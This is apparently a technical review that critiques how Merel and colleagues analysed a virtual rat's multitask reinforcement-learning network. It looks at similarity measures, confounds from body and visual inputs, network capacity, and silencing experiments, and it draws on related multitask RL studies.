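Posture alone does not distinguish a rat in mid-stride from one standing still with its legs in the same position. To capture movement, Merel and colleagues applied a *wavelet transform*, which measures how strongly a signal oscillates at different frequencies around each moment. They used 25 frequencies for each of the 15 posture numbers, which gave 375 values, and then reduced these to 15. Doing this for both the angles and the positions gave 30 numbers for movement.

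They calculated the movement numbers for three frequency ranges:

- slow, from 0.3 to 5 Hz (cycles per second)
- intermediate, from 1 to 25 Hz
- fast, from 5 to 25 Hz

The simulated rat gallops at 4 to 5 strides a second, which matches the rate in real rats. The rhythm of the gallop therefore falls at the top of the slow range. The fast range mostly captures what happens within a stride, such as the jolt when a paw lands. The slow range mixes the stride with turns, pauses and longer sequences of movement, so a difference there could reflect either a different strategy or a different running speed.

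To check that these numbers captured recognisable behaviours, Merel and colleagues mapped posture and intermediate-range movement together using *t-SNE*, which places similar moments close together. An automatic procedure divided the map into regions, which the researchers labelled by hand. The regions corresponded to behaviours such as running, jumping, rearing, climbing and spinning. The researchers compared neural activity between tasks using the 50 k-means categories instead of these labels.

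Merel and colleagues first analysed behaviour alone, plotting each description along the two directions in which it varied most. Joint speeds and actuator forces covered similar regions in all four tasks, while movement patterns differed more between tasks, especially in the slow range. Multidimensional scaling (MDS), which can take more dimensions into account, gave similar results. They base their claim of behavioural flexibility on these results.

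Some of the overlap at short timescales would probably appear however the rat had learned to run, because its legs have the same length and weight in every task, which limits the ways it can gallop. The difference at long timescales could arise without any new movements. A rat that gallops for most of a corridor trial but keeps stopping to turn in a maze will produce different slow patterns, even if it gallops and turns the same way in both. The behavioural result therefore establishes only that the tasks share movements, which is a precondition for reuse.

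### What the two parts of the network represent

Activity in the core typically changed over 1 to 10 seconds, while activity in the policy layers mostly changed within a second. Merel and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare each layer's similarity matrix with that of each description of the movement. The policy layers matched the fast movement patterns better than the core did. The core's match was moderate, and better for slow patterns than for fast ones.

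No layer represented forces or movement patterns very explicitly, even close to the output. Both the core and the policy layers resembled posture and behaviour more than joint forces. Merel and colleagues take this as a sign that representing behaviour helps produce actions from moment to moment. But part of the result could have a simpler explanation. The network commands positions, and the simulator calculates the forces from those commands and the body's current position, so the network may have little need to represent forces itself.

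Merel and colleagues next compared the tasks on a two-dimensional MDS map. The core's activity formed a distinct region for each task, but the policy layers' activity overlapped for some tasks. Such a map shows little about individual behaviours.

The CKA comparison of shared behaviours is more informative. Merel and colleagues found similar patterns in the last policy layer, but not in the core, for two pairs of tasks: maze forage with two-tap, and gaps run with maze forage. Similarity in the policy layers was strongest for fast movement patterns, while the core varied more between tasks for almost every description of behaviour. Networks with a single policy layer showed more similarity between tasks than deeper ones did.

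Merel and colleagues plot these scores but give no values in the text, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size. They say that the two similar pairs fit the behaviours the tasks share. Maze forage belongs to both pairs, which would make sense if it shares running with the corridor task and approaching an orb with the two-tap task. The corridor and two-tap tasks would then have less in common with each other.

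Bowl escape is in neither pair. The rat may move differently in the bowl, or the difference could come from the slopes, which change the body signals, or from the expert, which only this task used. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, but training without the expert would remove the last one. Merel and colleagues say that kickstarting with the expert made success more reliable, which suggests that some seeds learned all four tasks without it. Those are the seeds to examine.

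### The order of activity during a stride

CKA on averaged activity captures little about timing, so Merel and colleagues examined when units in the last policy layer were active during running. They averaged each unit's activity over many strides, using a 200-millisecond window around the middle of each stance, when the paws are on the ground. At 4 to 5 strides a second, this window covers most or all of a stride. The units peaked one after another, in largely the same order across tasks.

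Merel and colleagues sorted the units by their peaks in one task and kept that order when they plotted the other tasks. Sorting any set of units by their peaks produces a diagonal band in the plot, even when the activity is random, but a diagonal that also appears in another task cannot come from the sorting alone. This is better evidence of shared units than the CKA scores, because it keeps track of which unit is which.

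One problem, however, is that the comparison is partly circular. Merel and colleagues found the running strides from the activity of the last policy layer itself, by plotting its main directions of variation and picking out by hand the region that corresponded to mid-stance. If the rat had a second way of running that produced activity in some other region, they could have missed it, and the remaining strides would look alike because they were chosen for similar activity. This selection does not guarantee that all 128 units will agree, since it relies on only the main directions, but it favours agreement in the largest part of the signal.

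The other problem is that the plots show the absolute size of each unit's deviation from its average. A unit that rises well above its average in the corridor and falls equally far below it in the maze looks the same in both, even though such changes of sign can put the two population vectors at right angles. The plots can support a claim that the same units are active at the same point in the stride, but not that activity lies along the same directions.

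Both problems are easy to fix. Merel and colleagues recorded the rat's joint angles and sensory inputs, so a researcher could identify mid-stance from the paws and legs without looking at the network. They could then keep the sign of each unit's activity and calculate how well the sequences correlate between tasks. If the order still matched across tasks, the case that the network reuses units during running would be much stronger.

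Merel and colleagues also looked for rotations using *jPCA*, which finds planes in which the population vector circles most steadily. Rotations were slower in the core than in the policy layers. In the two-tap task, the fastest rotation in the policy layers followed the phase of running. In the maze, the main rotations in the policy layers again followed features of locomotion such as running phase, while those in the core were associated with reaching an orb and discovering where new ones were.

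Merel and colleagues fitted the planes separately for each task, so the rotations don't establish that the two tasks share the dynamics of running. Activity could rotate with the stride in both tasks but in different planes. Testing for shared dynamics would require fitting the planes in one task, projecting activity from the other task onto them, and checking that it circles in the same direction and at the same rate for a given stride frequency.

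### Similar movements produce similar inputs

The most serious alternative explanation is that similar body signals, which reach the policy layers through the shortcut, could make activity there look alike in two tasks even if the network had learned nothing it could use in both. When the rat gallops, its joints and paws send much the same signals in the corridor as in the maze, and similar inputs tend to produce similar activity.

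Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, show how strong this effect can be. They trained recurrent networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles, and fed the arm's state back to the network after a 50-millisecond delay. In one task the network had to hold the arm in place while a force pushed it away. The network's activity rotated, and a linear formula predicted the activity in the rotating planes almost perfectly from the feedback, with an R² of 0.99.

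They then trained networks without recurrent connections. The activity of these networks could change only in response to changing inputs, yet it still rotated. When a recurrent network had to follow a target moving at a constant speed, a purely rotational model fit its activity much worse (0.13) than when the network held the arm in place (0.55). The rotation depended heavily on how the arm was moving. Similar rotations in two of the rat's tasks might therefore reflect little more than a similar stride.

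Suppose the rat had learned to run separately for two tasks, using different sets of units in the same policy layer, and that both sets received the joint angles. The activity of both sets might then rise and fall with every stride in both tasks, although only one set moved the legs in each. Recordings from the two tasks would show the same units active in the same order, and CKA could be high. Silencing one set would reveal the separation, because it would disrupt running in only one task.

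Merel and colleagues found that activity varied less from trial to trial between the two taps than at other times. They explain that, because the units have no noise of their own, the variation must come from noise in the rat's actions, which reaches the units when the rat senses its own movement. They do not test how much of the similarity between tasks also comes from the rat sensing its own movement.

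Two results count against the simplest version of this explanation. First, the core also receives body signals, though in condensed form and without the direct shortcut, and its activity is much less similar between tasks, so body signals alone do not make every layer's activity similar. Second, if the policy layers merely reflected the state of the body, their activity should closely match joint angles and movement patterns, and it did not. The inputs could still contribute a lot, because the policy layers receive body signals more directly than the core does, and a layer can transform its inputs considerably and still respond to similar inputs in similar ways.

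An untrained baseline is necessary because networks with random weights can also produce high similarity scores. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, describes a case in which two random networks scored higher on CKA than two networks that had learned the same task. If the rat's untrained policy layers scored as high as the trained ones, the CKA result would not be evidence of learned reuse.

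Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, offer a way to correct the scores themselves. They calculate a similarity matrix for the inputs, K₀, and subtract as much of it as possible from the layer's matrix, K:

K′ = K − αK₀,

where the number α is chosen to make what remains as small as possible. They then calculate CKA from the remainders, after a technical adjustment that turns each one back into a valid similarity matrix.

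The correction can change which pair of networks looks more similar. Cui and colleagues compared the first layers of two image networks whose weights they had scrambled with noise, and got a CKA of 0.99. A trained network and a copy further trained on other images scored only 0.95. After the correction, the scrambled pair fell to 0.43 and the trained pair to 0.72.

A simple example shows why the correction can change CKA so much. Suppose a layer's similarity matrix in each task is three times an input component shared by both tasks, plus a component found only in that task. If the components are equal in size and unrelated to one another, CKA is (3 × 3)/(3² + 1²), or 0.9. All of that similarity comes from the inputs, so removing their contribution lowers CKA to 0.

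For the rat, the researcher would calculate K₀ from the body signals, separately for each task. But this correction may remove too much, because body signals are closely tied to the behaviour the network is producing, and subtracting them also removes similarity that comes from genuine reuse. A high score after the correction would be good evidence that the policy layers share more than their inputs, but a low score would be hard to interpret.

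### The tasks look different

The camera could explain why the core separates the tasks. A corridor, a maze, a bowl and an open field look different, and the core receives a condensed version of the camera's images at every step. Even a core with random weights might put the four tasks in different regions of an MDS map, so this separation is weak evidence that the core represents a strategy for each task.

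Merel and colleagues do not test whether the core represents anything about the task beyond its appearance. Differences in appearance could also affect the policy layers, which receive the condensed image features through a shortcut. In both maze forage and two-tap, the rat looks at an orb and moves towards it, so some of the similarity between them might come from what the rat sees.

A researcher could test whether appearance explains the separation by giving the corridor new colours and textures but keeping its rules, letting the rat adapt if necessary, and measuring how much the core's activity changes. If it changes as much as it does between the corridor and the maze, appearance is enough to explain the separation. If activity stays similar across the two corridors but remains different in the maze, the core represents something the corridors share, such as the layout or the way the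 rat earns reward.

The reverse test would use two rules in rooms that look alike. For instance, the rat could sometimes earn reward for collecting orbs and sometimes for running at a target speed in the same maze. A brief signal at the start would tell it which rule applied, and the researcher would compare activity only after the signal had gone. Any difference that remained while the rat ran through the same passage at the same speed would have to come from the network's memory of the rule, or from what the rat had seen and done since the signal, because the current image would be the same under both rules.

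### The core learned only to predict reward

The core's training provides another reason to expect task-specific activity, because the same stride can affect expected future reward differently in different tasks. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and a rat in the corridor earns 1 unit of reward at every step. Its value is always 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, so a stride leaves it unchanged. Suppose also that a rat in the maze is 100 steps from the only orb, which is worth 1 unit. Its value is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and climbs to 1 as the rat gets closer. A core that predicts reward accurately has to distinguish the two runs, even if the movements are identical.

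In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found a similar division in agents with very different designs. Their main experiments used Procgen, a set of 16 video games, each with many levels. They compared agents whose actor and critic shared a representation with agents whose actor and critic had separate ones, and measured how much information each representation contained.

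In one widely used training method, using separate networks for the actor and critic instead of a shared one increased the critic's information about which level the agent was playing by 35 per cent and reduced the actor's by 20 per cent. It also increased the actor's information about the agent's actions by 23 per cent and reduced the critic's by 48 per cent. If video-game levels resemble the rat's tasks, a core that learns only to predict reward should distinguish tasks strongly, and the policy layers should do so less.

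Garcin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act well, it only has to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject, so two internal states are enough for any line. To predict its future reward, it also has to track how many parts are left, which depends on the line. The best representation for prediction might not contain enough information to make the right choice. This may be one reason the rat's shortcuts matter, because without them the policy layers would depend on a core that had learned only what prediction requires.

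Merel and colleagues describe the core as representing value and the policy layers as producing movement, and they say this is consistent with how they trained the two parts. They regard the match as a check on their methods, because tools from neuroscience recovered roles that the researchers already knew. This gives some reason to trust the same tools in a brain, where nobody knows the roles in advance.

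This is a fair argument, but it makes the contrast between the core and the policy layers less of a discovery, since one would largely expect it from the design. The similarity within the policy layers is more informative, because their training rewards successful action in each task and never explicitly rewards similar activity between tasks.

To find out whether the core represents more than expected reward, a researcher could compare moments from two tasks when the rat is making the same movement and the core predicts the same value. If the core's activity still differs, value at that moment doesn't fully explain the difference, although the core might be representing different predictions about when the reward will arrive. A stronger test would be to retrain the network with the policy's corrections flowing back into the core. If the core's activity then became more similar between tasks,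 much of its original task-specific activity would be due to blocking those corrections.

### Fifty categories may be too coarse

The last difficulty is how to divide continuous movement into units. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that the answer is not clear in advance and that there are probably many natural ways to do it. They use eight descriptions of the movement, which guards against depending too much on any one. But they use 50 categories for all eight, and do not report whether the results change with a different number.

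Coarse categories can make two tasks look more or less alike than they are. For example, a category might contain both trotting and galloping, each of which the network represents identically in the corridor and the maze. If galloping makes up 90 per cent of the category in the corridor but only half in the maze, the category's average representation will differ between the tasks even though the network reuses both representations exactly. Averaging over a category can also hide a brief difference, such as preparation for a jump that occurs only in the corridor.

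Rare categories are also a concern. Merel and colleagues count a category as shared if it occurs in both tasks, and they mention no minimum number of moments. EnvPool lists time limits of 20 seconds for bowl escape and 30 seconds for the other tasks. If the original recordings had the same limits, 25 trials of each task would give at most 137,500 moments per network, or an average of 2,750 per category. That is enough for a common behaviour, but a category that makes up most of one task might occur only a few times in another, and its average there would be unreliable.

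Chance might also explain part of the difference between the core and the last policy layer. Both use the same categories for any given pair of tasks, but chance scores are higher for a layer whose activity varies along more dimensions. With 30 shared categories, the average chance score is 9/29, or 0.31, for a layer whose activity effectively varies along nine dimensions in both tasks, and 3/29, or 0.10, for a layer with three. If activity in the policy layers varies along more dimensions than in a core that has learned only to predict reward, the policy layers would score higher even without reuse.

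A shuffled baseline for each layer would settle this, and repeating the analysis with 20, 100 and 200 categories would show whether the choice of 50 matters. A researcher could also avoid categories by pairing moments from two tasks that match in posture, speed and paw contact, and testing whether the population vectors agree unit by unit, which CKA cannot do.

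## Whether network size and training method change the sharing

Merel and colleagues trained versions of the rat's network whose policy had one, two or three recurrent layers of 128 units each. They trained the deeper policies with and without *skip connections*, which carry activity past a layer. Comparing these versions gives some indication of whether a larger network shares less between tasks.

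### One policy layer or several

In nearly every version, the policy layers matched fast movement patterns better than the core did. This is unsurprising, because the training signals were the same throughout. The core also varied more between tasks than the policy layers did, but Merel and colleagues do not say whether this held in every version.

For behaviours that occurred in two tasks, representations in one-layer policies were markedly more similar between the tasks, as measured by CKA, than those in deeper policies. Merel and colleagues infer that networks with less capacity have to rely on "a smaller, shared behavioral representation across tasks". They plot a point for each seed but don't report averages, so the size of the effect is unclear.

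The inference is plausible, and *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) gives a similar idea a mathematical form. If several tasks all depend on one bottleneck Z, then

I(Z; Y₁) + I(Z; Y₂) + … ≤ C + TC,

where I(Z; Y₁) is the information that the bottleneck carries about the correct output for task 1, C is the bottleneck's capacity, and TC measures how much the tasks' outputs have in common. Suppose two tasks need 3 bits each and the bottleneck holds 4. It can serve both tasks fully only if their outputs have at least 2 bits in common. A network that is short of room must therefore exploit what the tasks have in common or do worse at some of them.

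There are two problems with applying this inequality to the rat. First, it describes a bottleneck that serves every task on the same input, whereas the rat does one task at a time, so its activity never has to carry the outputs for the other three. Any shortage of capacity is more likely to be in the weights, which have to store the solutions to all four tasks. Second, a network with spare capacity can satisfy the inequality with either shared or separate solutions, so the inequality does not predict that larger networks will separate their tasks. Much larger networks that learn from correct answers instead of reward still share dynamics between tasks, so a shortage of capacity cannot be the only cause of sharing.

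Merel and colleagues also infer that the shared representation is smaller, but CKA does not measure size. Testing this would require measuring the effective number of dimensions in each policy.

### What else changes with the number of layers

A three-layer policy has 384 units and a one-layer policy has 128, but capacity is not the only difference between them.

One difference is that the single layer of a one-layer policy drives the body directly, while the first layer of a three-layer policy is two layers further from the motor output. In the three-layer policies, the first layer represented slow movement patterns more strongly and the last layer represented fast ones more strongly. Since similarity between tasks was greatest for fast patterns, the earlier layers may well have been less similar across tasks than the last.

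This matters if the scores are averages over layers. Suppose the three layers of a deep policy have cross-task CKA scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and a one-layer policy scores 0.7. The deep policy's average is 0.53, which looks like less sharing, even though the layer that drives the body scores 0.7 in both policies. Merel and colleagues averaged over policy layers when they compared what each architecture encoded, but they do not say whether they did so when they compared tasks. The choice of layer can matter in other networks too. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) compared models that had each learned a single task and found that CKA between them rose in later layers.

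One-layer and deep policies also differ in their access to body signals. A one-layer policy receives these signals directly, while the last layer of a deep policy without skip connections receives them only after earlier layers have transformed them. Similar strides produce similar body signals, so direct access alone could raise a one-layer policy's similarity between tasks. If so, deep policies with skip connections might look more like one-layer policies than deep policies without them do. Merel and colleagues trained both kinds of deep policy but draw no conclusion about the effect of skip connections.

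The chance level may also differ. A one-layer policy has to fit into 128 units what a deeper policy can spread over several layers, so its activity may vary along more dimensions. That would raise its chance score, so its CKA could be higher without more reuse.

Finally, the networks may produce different movements. A rat with a one-layer policy might run more uniformly from task to task, which would also make its network activity more similar across tasks. Merel and colleagues do not compare the movements of the different architectures.

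### How to test the capacity explanation

The obvious experiment is to vary the number of units per layer, keep the number of layers fixed, and compare only the layer nearest the output.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, used this design for a different question, which was when tasks begin to interfere with each other. Their network had one hidden layer, which they varied from 1 to 20 units, with 100 seeds at each size. They used two families of two tasks and trained a separate network on each of the four pairs that take one task from each family. They scored every answer +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong, and averaged the product of the two tasks' scores to get a number E for each pair. They then calculated

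S = E₁₁ + E₁₂ + E₂₁ − E₂₂.

If a network solves each task the same way regardless of the other task, S cannot exceed 2. With three hidden units, the four averages were 1.00, 0.91, 0.93 and 0.53, so S was 2.31. This means that how a network answered one task depended on which other task it had learned. With four units S was 2.04, and with seven or more it was 2.00 and every run had almost no error.

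Wu and colleagues did not measure whether tasks shared an encoding, so their result cannot confirm the explanation for the rat, but it does suggest which network sizes to test. Scarcity had an effect only over a narrow range of sizes, in which some networks were still making mistakes. Merel and colleagues do not report that one-layer policies performed worse, and 128 units may be more than the four tasks need. A useful experiment would therefore start with layers small enough that the rat begins to fail, perhaps 8 or 16 units, and go up to 512.

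It should also include deeper policies of matched size. In an LSTM, the number of weights grows with the square of the number of units, so it is impossible to match both at once. Leaving aside inputs from outside the policy, three layers of 128 units have about 328,000 weights. A single layer has the same number with 286 units, not 384. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Cause of the similarity | Widen a one-layer policy | Add layers but keep the number of weights, and measure the last layer |
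|---|---|---|
| Shortage of capacity | Similarity falls | No change |
| Closeness to the motor output | No change | No change |
| Direct access to body signals | No change | Similarity falls |

More than one cause may contribute, and the results would then be mixed. The researcher would also need the usual controls for chance and for differences in movement.

### Sharing layers between skills

All of the rat's policy weights are available in every task. Other researchers have directly controlled how many layers different behaviours share. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns to play Craftax, a survival game with crafting and combat. A language model divides a long goal into skills, such as entering a dungeon or killing eight orcs, and reinforcement learning trains a policy for each skill.

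Zabounidis and colleagues varied the number of layers that the skills shared from zero (a separate network for each skill) to three (a single network for all skills). On the orc skill, success was about 60 per cent with one or two shared layers and about 50 per cent with zero or three. On entering the dungeon, it was about 60 per cent with a single network and about 50 per cent with separate networks. They report that sharing one or two layers worked best across the tasks they tested. Their explanation is that shared early layers learn perception and spatial reasoning that every skill can use, while separate final layers stop the skills from interfering with each other.

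The experiment also changed the total size of the system, because sharing more layers reduces the number of weights. The standard version, which shares one layer, has roughly 8.5 to 11.7 million weights for 8 to 12 skills, of which only about 3 million are active for any one skill. Fully separate networks had the most weights but never performed best, so extra capacity does not explain the benefit of sharing.

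Zabounidis and colleagues measured success rather than network activity, so their results do not establish that the skills shared an encoding. A shared layer can help because it learns from every skill's experience, or because a new skill starts with a layer already trained on earlier skills. The layer could still use one set of units in the dungeon and another above ground. Separate networks could also learn similar encodings without sharing any weights. To test for reuse, a researcher could apply cross-task decoding to a shared layer while the agent does the same thing, such as fleeing from an enemy, under two skills.

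The best arrangement in Craftax was nearly the reverse of the one Merel and colleagues describe. In Craftax the skills shared early layers and had separate final ones, whereas in the rat the core distinguished the tasks and the layers nearer the output were more alike across tasks. The kind of action may explain the difference. A Craftax agent picks one of up to 43 commands and the game carries it out, but the rat's last layers have to coordinate the same body in every task, so there is much more for them to share.

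There is some evidence that a common body matters. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025), which increased both network size and task variety, found that tasks with the same body usually helped each other, while tasks with different bodies did so only in some cases. Larger networks consistently performed better, although the paper states that its results do not clarify when one task will help another. These results measure performance, not how the networks encode the tasks.

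### Predictive training and separate task features

A network can perform better on many tasks while its activity becomes more clearly separated by task. Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent called MR.Q. Its *encoder*, the part of the network that turns observations into a list of 512 features, learns from reward. It also learns to predict its own next features, the next reward and whether the episode will end. The agent uses these predictions only to shape the features, not to plan.

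Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared MR.Q with a version that had no encoder and worked directly from the observations. MR.Q did better in three of four groups of tasks and about equally well in the fourth. On a two-dimensional map of its features, the tasks formed well-separated clusters. The features also varied along more dimensions. In one group of 12 tasks, capturing 95 per cent of the variance took 89 dimensions with the encoder and 21 without it. In a group of six tasks, the figures were 66 and 15.

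Good multitask agents could still rely on a small common repertoire despite this result because, as with the rat's core, separate clusters on a map are compatible with shared directions. Obando-Ceron and colleagues did not compare individual behaviours across tasks. Some of the tasks also used different bodies, so there was less movement to share than in the rat.

The cause of the separation is also unclear. The comparison removed the whole encoder, not just its predictive training, so either the encoder itself or that training could be responsible. Unlike the rat, both agents also received a written instruction for each task, encoded as a list of numbers. An encoder that preserved or amplified the differences between these instructions would separate the tasks even if it represented movement the same way in all of them.

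MR.Q's features also transferred well. After training on 200 tasks, the agent trained on each of 28 new ones for 200,000 steps and averaged a score of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for Newt, an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. An agent can therefore separate tasks clearly and still learn new ones quickly, but these two agents differ too much for the comparison to show that separation helped.

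In the study, many units in the critic became *dormant*, meaning almost always inactive, when the encoder was removed. In a separate test on single tasks, enlarging a standard agent's network helped little or not at all unless the agent also learned to predict. The number of units is therefore only an upper limit on the capacity a network uses. If many units in the rat's three-layer policies were dormant, those policies may not have had much more usable capacity than the one-layer policies. A width experiment should count the active units in each network.

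### Learning values or learning actions

The learning objective can change a representation even when the architecture and the task stay the same. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two agents to find a goal in a maze with six successive two-way choices. Both agents used the same encoder design and saw the same images. One learned by DQN, which estimates the future reward for each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The other learned by PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and uses reward estimates only to guide the adjustments.

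Halvagal and colleagues measured how similar each agent's activity was for two kinds of position pairs. In the first kind, the two positions were equivalent by symmetry. For example, in a grid of four squares with the goal at the top right, the square below the goal and the square to its left are equivalent. Both are one step from the goal, though the best move is up from the first and right from the second. In the second kind, the two positions had the same best action but could be at different distances from the goal.

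After training, DQN's activity was much more alike for symmetrical positions, while PPO's was much more alike for positions with the same best action. Symmetrical pairs made up 2.4 per cent of all pairs, and same-action pairs made up 30 per cent. Only 5 per cent of the same-action pairs were also symmetrical, so PPO's result could not have come from the symmetrical pairs.

DQN also learns from stored experience, whereas PPO learns from its current behaviour. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent, SARSA, in a smaller maze. SARSA learns values, as DQN does, but from current behaviour, as PPO does. Its activity resembled DQN's, so the learning objective is the more likely cause. The pattern was weaker in other tasks. In a pole-balancing task, both DQN and PPO represented the chosen action strongly, but only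 DQN also represented mirrored states as similar. In the video game Pong, DQN's preference for mirrored states was slight.

The difference may affect transfer. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one of three Atari games and then on another. DQN's average score on the second game was higher than when it trained from scratch in five of the six pairings, though in one by only 0.01, while PPO's was lower in five. After training on Space Invaders, DQN scored 5.45 in Breakout, up from 4.15, but 5.89 in Pong, down from 11.78. Each condition had only three seeds, and Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between representation and transfer as a correlation.

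*Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (2021) found that the training objective changed what the rat's visual layers represented even when the architecture stayed the same. This adds support for the idea that the rat's core and policy layers differ because of their training, not their size. Layers that learn actions should group moments by the movement required, so they should represent a stride in the corridor and a stride in the maze similarly, even if the layers are very wide. However, each agent in the maze learned only one task, so the study does not measure whether behaviours share an encoding across tasks.

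The training signal cannot explain why one-layer policies scored higher than deeper ones, because all of them learned from the same signal. A researcher could compare the effects of training signal and network size by training the policy layers to predict reward as well as choose actions, at several widths. If the similarity between tasks fell at every width, the training signal would matter regardless of the network's capacity.

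## Interventions on agents trained for several tasks

Recordings can show that two tasks produce similar activity, but not whether that activity has the same function in both. The activity of a unit in the rat's last policy layer may rise and fall with the stride because the unit drives the legs, or only because it receives signals from them. Silencing the unit, by fixing its activity at zero or at its mean, distinguishes these cases, because the rat keeps running if the unit only receives signals from the legs.

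### The decisive test

A decisive test of reuse needs two tasks that share a sub-behaviour. For example, if a simulated rat runs in both a corridor and a maze, a researcher can find the units it needs for running in the corridor, silence them while it searches the maze, and check whether it can no longer run but can still turn and rear.

| Effect in the maze | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The rat cannot run but still turns and rears | Both tasks use these units for running |
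| The rat runs normally | Running in the maze depends on other units, or the network has a backup |
| The rat cannot move properly at all | The units serve movement in general |
| The rat runs well but to the wrong places | The units help to select or direct running, and other units produce it |

Ranking the units by their activity during the stride would bring back the original ambiguity, because units that only track the legs' movement would also rank highly. A better method is to silence small groups of units while the agent is in the corridor and rank them by how much this damages the stride. Silencing large groups causes accidental damage. If running in the maze depends on 30 of the layer's 128 units, a random 64 would include about 15 of those 30.

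The effect also depends on the value at which the researcher fixes the units. If a unit's activation stays near 5 in the maze and near 0 in the corridor because it signals which task the rat is in, fixing it at 0 in the maze would remove that signal and might disrupt everything the rat does. Using the unit's average for the maze instead would keep the signal and remove only the variation during movement.

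The researcher needs to compare the intervention with two others, one on the same number of randomly chosen units and one on a set of units chosen for its role in turning. They should measure the movement itself rather than the number of orbs collected, since a rat that cannot turn will also collect fewer orbs.

If the rat still runs in the maze, the researcher should repeat the test in reverse, starting with the units needed to run in the maze. If the network has separate solutions for the two tasks, the tests should show a double dissociation. The researcher should also test directions of activity, because Saha and colleagues found networks in which removing directions revealed a separation that silencing units did not. Researchers have run similar tests on clusters of units in networks trained on cognitive tasks, but these tests are harder to run on an agent with a body, because a rat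 that stumbles also changes its own inputs.

### Silencing and stimulating the rat's network

Merel and colleagues silenced parts of the rat's network in the two-tap task. In the two seeds with stereotyped rears or spinning jumps, they ranked the units by how strongly their activity changed during these movements. They then fixed groups of units at their mean activity between the first and second taps.

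Silencing 64 units, half of the last policy layer, disrupted the spinning jump. In one example the rat could not perform the jump at all. When the silenced units were instead core units that had also changed their activity during the behaviour, the rat still jumped but sometimes missed the orb. Across several numbers of silenced units, silencing the core reduced task success less than silencing the policy layers.

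The missed orbs are consistent with the core helping to direct a movement that the policy layers produce. But much of this is to be expected from the network's wiring. The last policy layer sends its output straight to the body, so large changes there are bound to affect movement. The policy layers also receive body signals and image features through shortcuts, so they could produce a jump while part of the core is silent.

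Merel and colleagues also tried to evoke behaviours. They recorded a layer's average activity over the course of a movement, then overwrote the layer's memory with this recording at another moment. During the two-tap task, this sometimes made the rat spin as it often does when searching the maze. The method worked more reliably in layers closer to the motor output, and its effect depended on the rat's posture and current behaviour. Replaying core activity rarely produced spins but occasionally produced dashes, which resembled the way many of the trained rats search the maze.

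Replaying the network activity from a spin in the maze could make the rat spin in the two-tap task even if the rat never uses that activity there, because a rat with two separate ways of spinning has both in the same network. A spin in the two-tap task that looks like one from the maze is therefore not enough to establish reuse. Stimulation shows that a pattern of activity is sufficient to produce a movement, but reuse also requires that the rat depend on the same pattern in both tasks.

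The effect of overwriting the last policy layer depends on posture because overwriting it is close to replaying the motor commands, and the same joint targets produce a different movement from a different starting posture.

The silencing experiment falls short of the decisive test mainly because Merel and colleagues chose and silenced the units in the same task. They do not report whether the units that mattered for the jump also mattered for spinning in the maze, whether the rat could still run normally, or what happened when they silenced 64 random units. Two seeds is also a small sample, especially since different seeds learn different movements.

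The missing experiment, silencing units chosen in one task and testing the agent in another, would be straightforward in simulation. Corridor running and maze running are the best tasks to start with, because both involve galloping and produced similar activity patterns in the last policy layer. If silencing 10 or 15 units chosen in the corridor stopped the gallop in the maze but left turning intact, and silencing random groups of the same size did not have this effect, that would be far stronger evidence for shared units than any similarity score.

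### Masks on an underwater navigator

Another kind of intervention removes connections instead of silencing units. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) applied it to networks already trained on several navigation tasks. In MiniGrid, a simple grid world, the agent had to collect objects of a given colour (red, blue, purple or grey). In HoloOcean, an underwater simulator, it steered a vehicle to a given species, represented by a coloured square.

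Both agents use a form of DQN, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Unlike the rat, these agents receive a task cue, a list with one entry per target. The current target's entry is 1 and the others are 0.

Like Csordás and colleagues, Liu and colleagues froze the weights and trained a separate mask for each task. Each weight i has an adjustable number lᵢ, which the function σ turns into a value between 0 and 1. The mask keeps the weight if σ(lᵢ) is above 0.5 and sets it to zero otherwise. Training minimises

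L = E[(Q(s, a) − Q_masked(s, a))²] + λ Σ σ(lᵢ).

The first term is the average squared error between the full network's values and the masked network's values, over states from the task. The second is a penalty for keeping weights, and λ sets its strength. A weight is removed if the penalty for keeping it is larger than the error from removing it.

| | MiniGrid | HoloOcean |
|---|---|---|
| Weights removed | 12.82% | 33.37% |
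| Remaining weights that all tasks share | 96.84% | 98.23% |
| Remaining weights specific to one task | 1.58% | 1.45% |
| Task-specific weights attached to the task cue | 81.25% | 85.46% |

The overlap is much larger than chance would produce. If four independent masks each kept 87 per cent of the weights at random, only about 58 per cent of the weights kept by at least one mask would be kept by all four. For three masks that each kept two thirds, the figure would be about 31 per cent. The result also counts against the idea that one set of weights holds several networks that never work at the same time, because the mask for red could then have deleted the blue network with little loss of performance on red.

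But random masks are a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues found that the masks removed most of the connections of certain units, which apparently contribute little to any task. Masks that have only these removals in common will still overlap more than random ones. Light pruning also makes weights look shared, because a weight that changes the values a great deal when the agent seeks red, but only slightly when it seeks blue, can survive in both masks. Raising λ until performance starts to fall would show whether the tasks still share weights when each mask keeps only those its task needs. Training two masks for the same task from different starting points would give an estimate of the highest overlap to expect between tasks.

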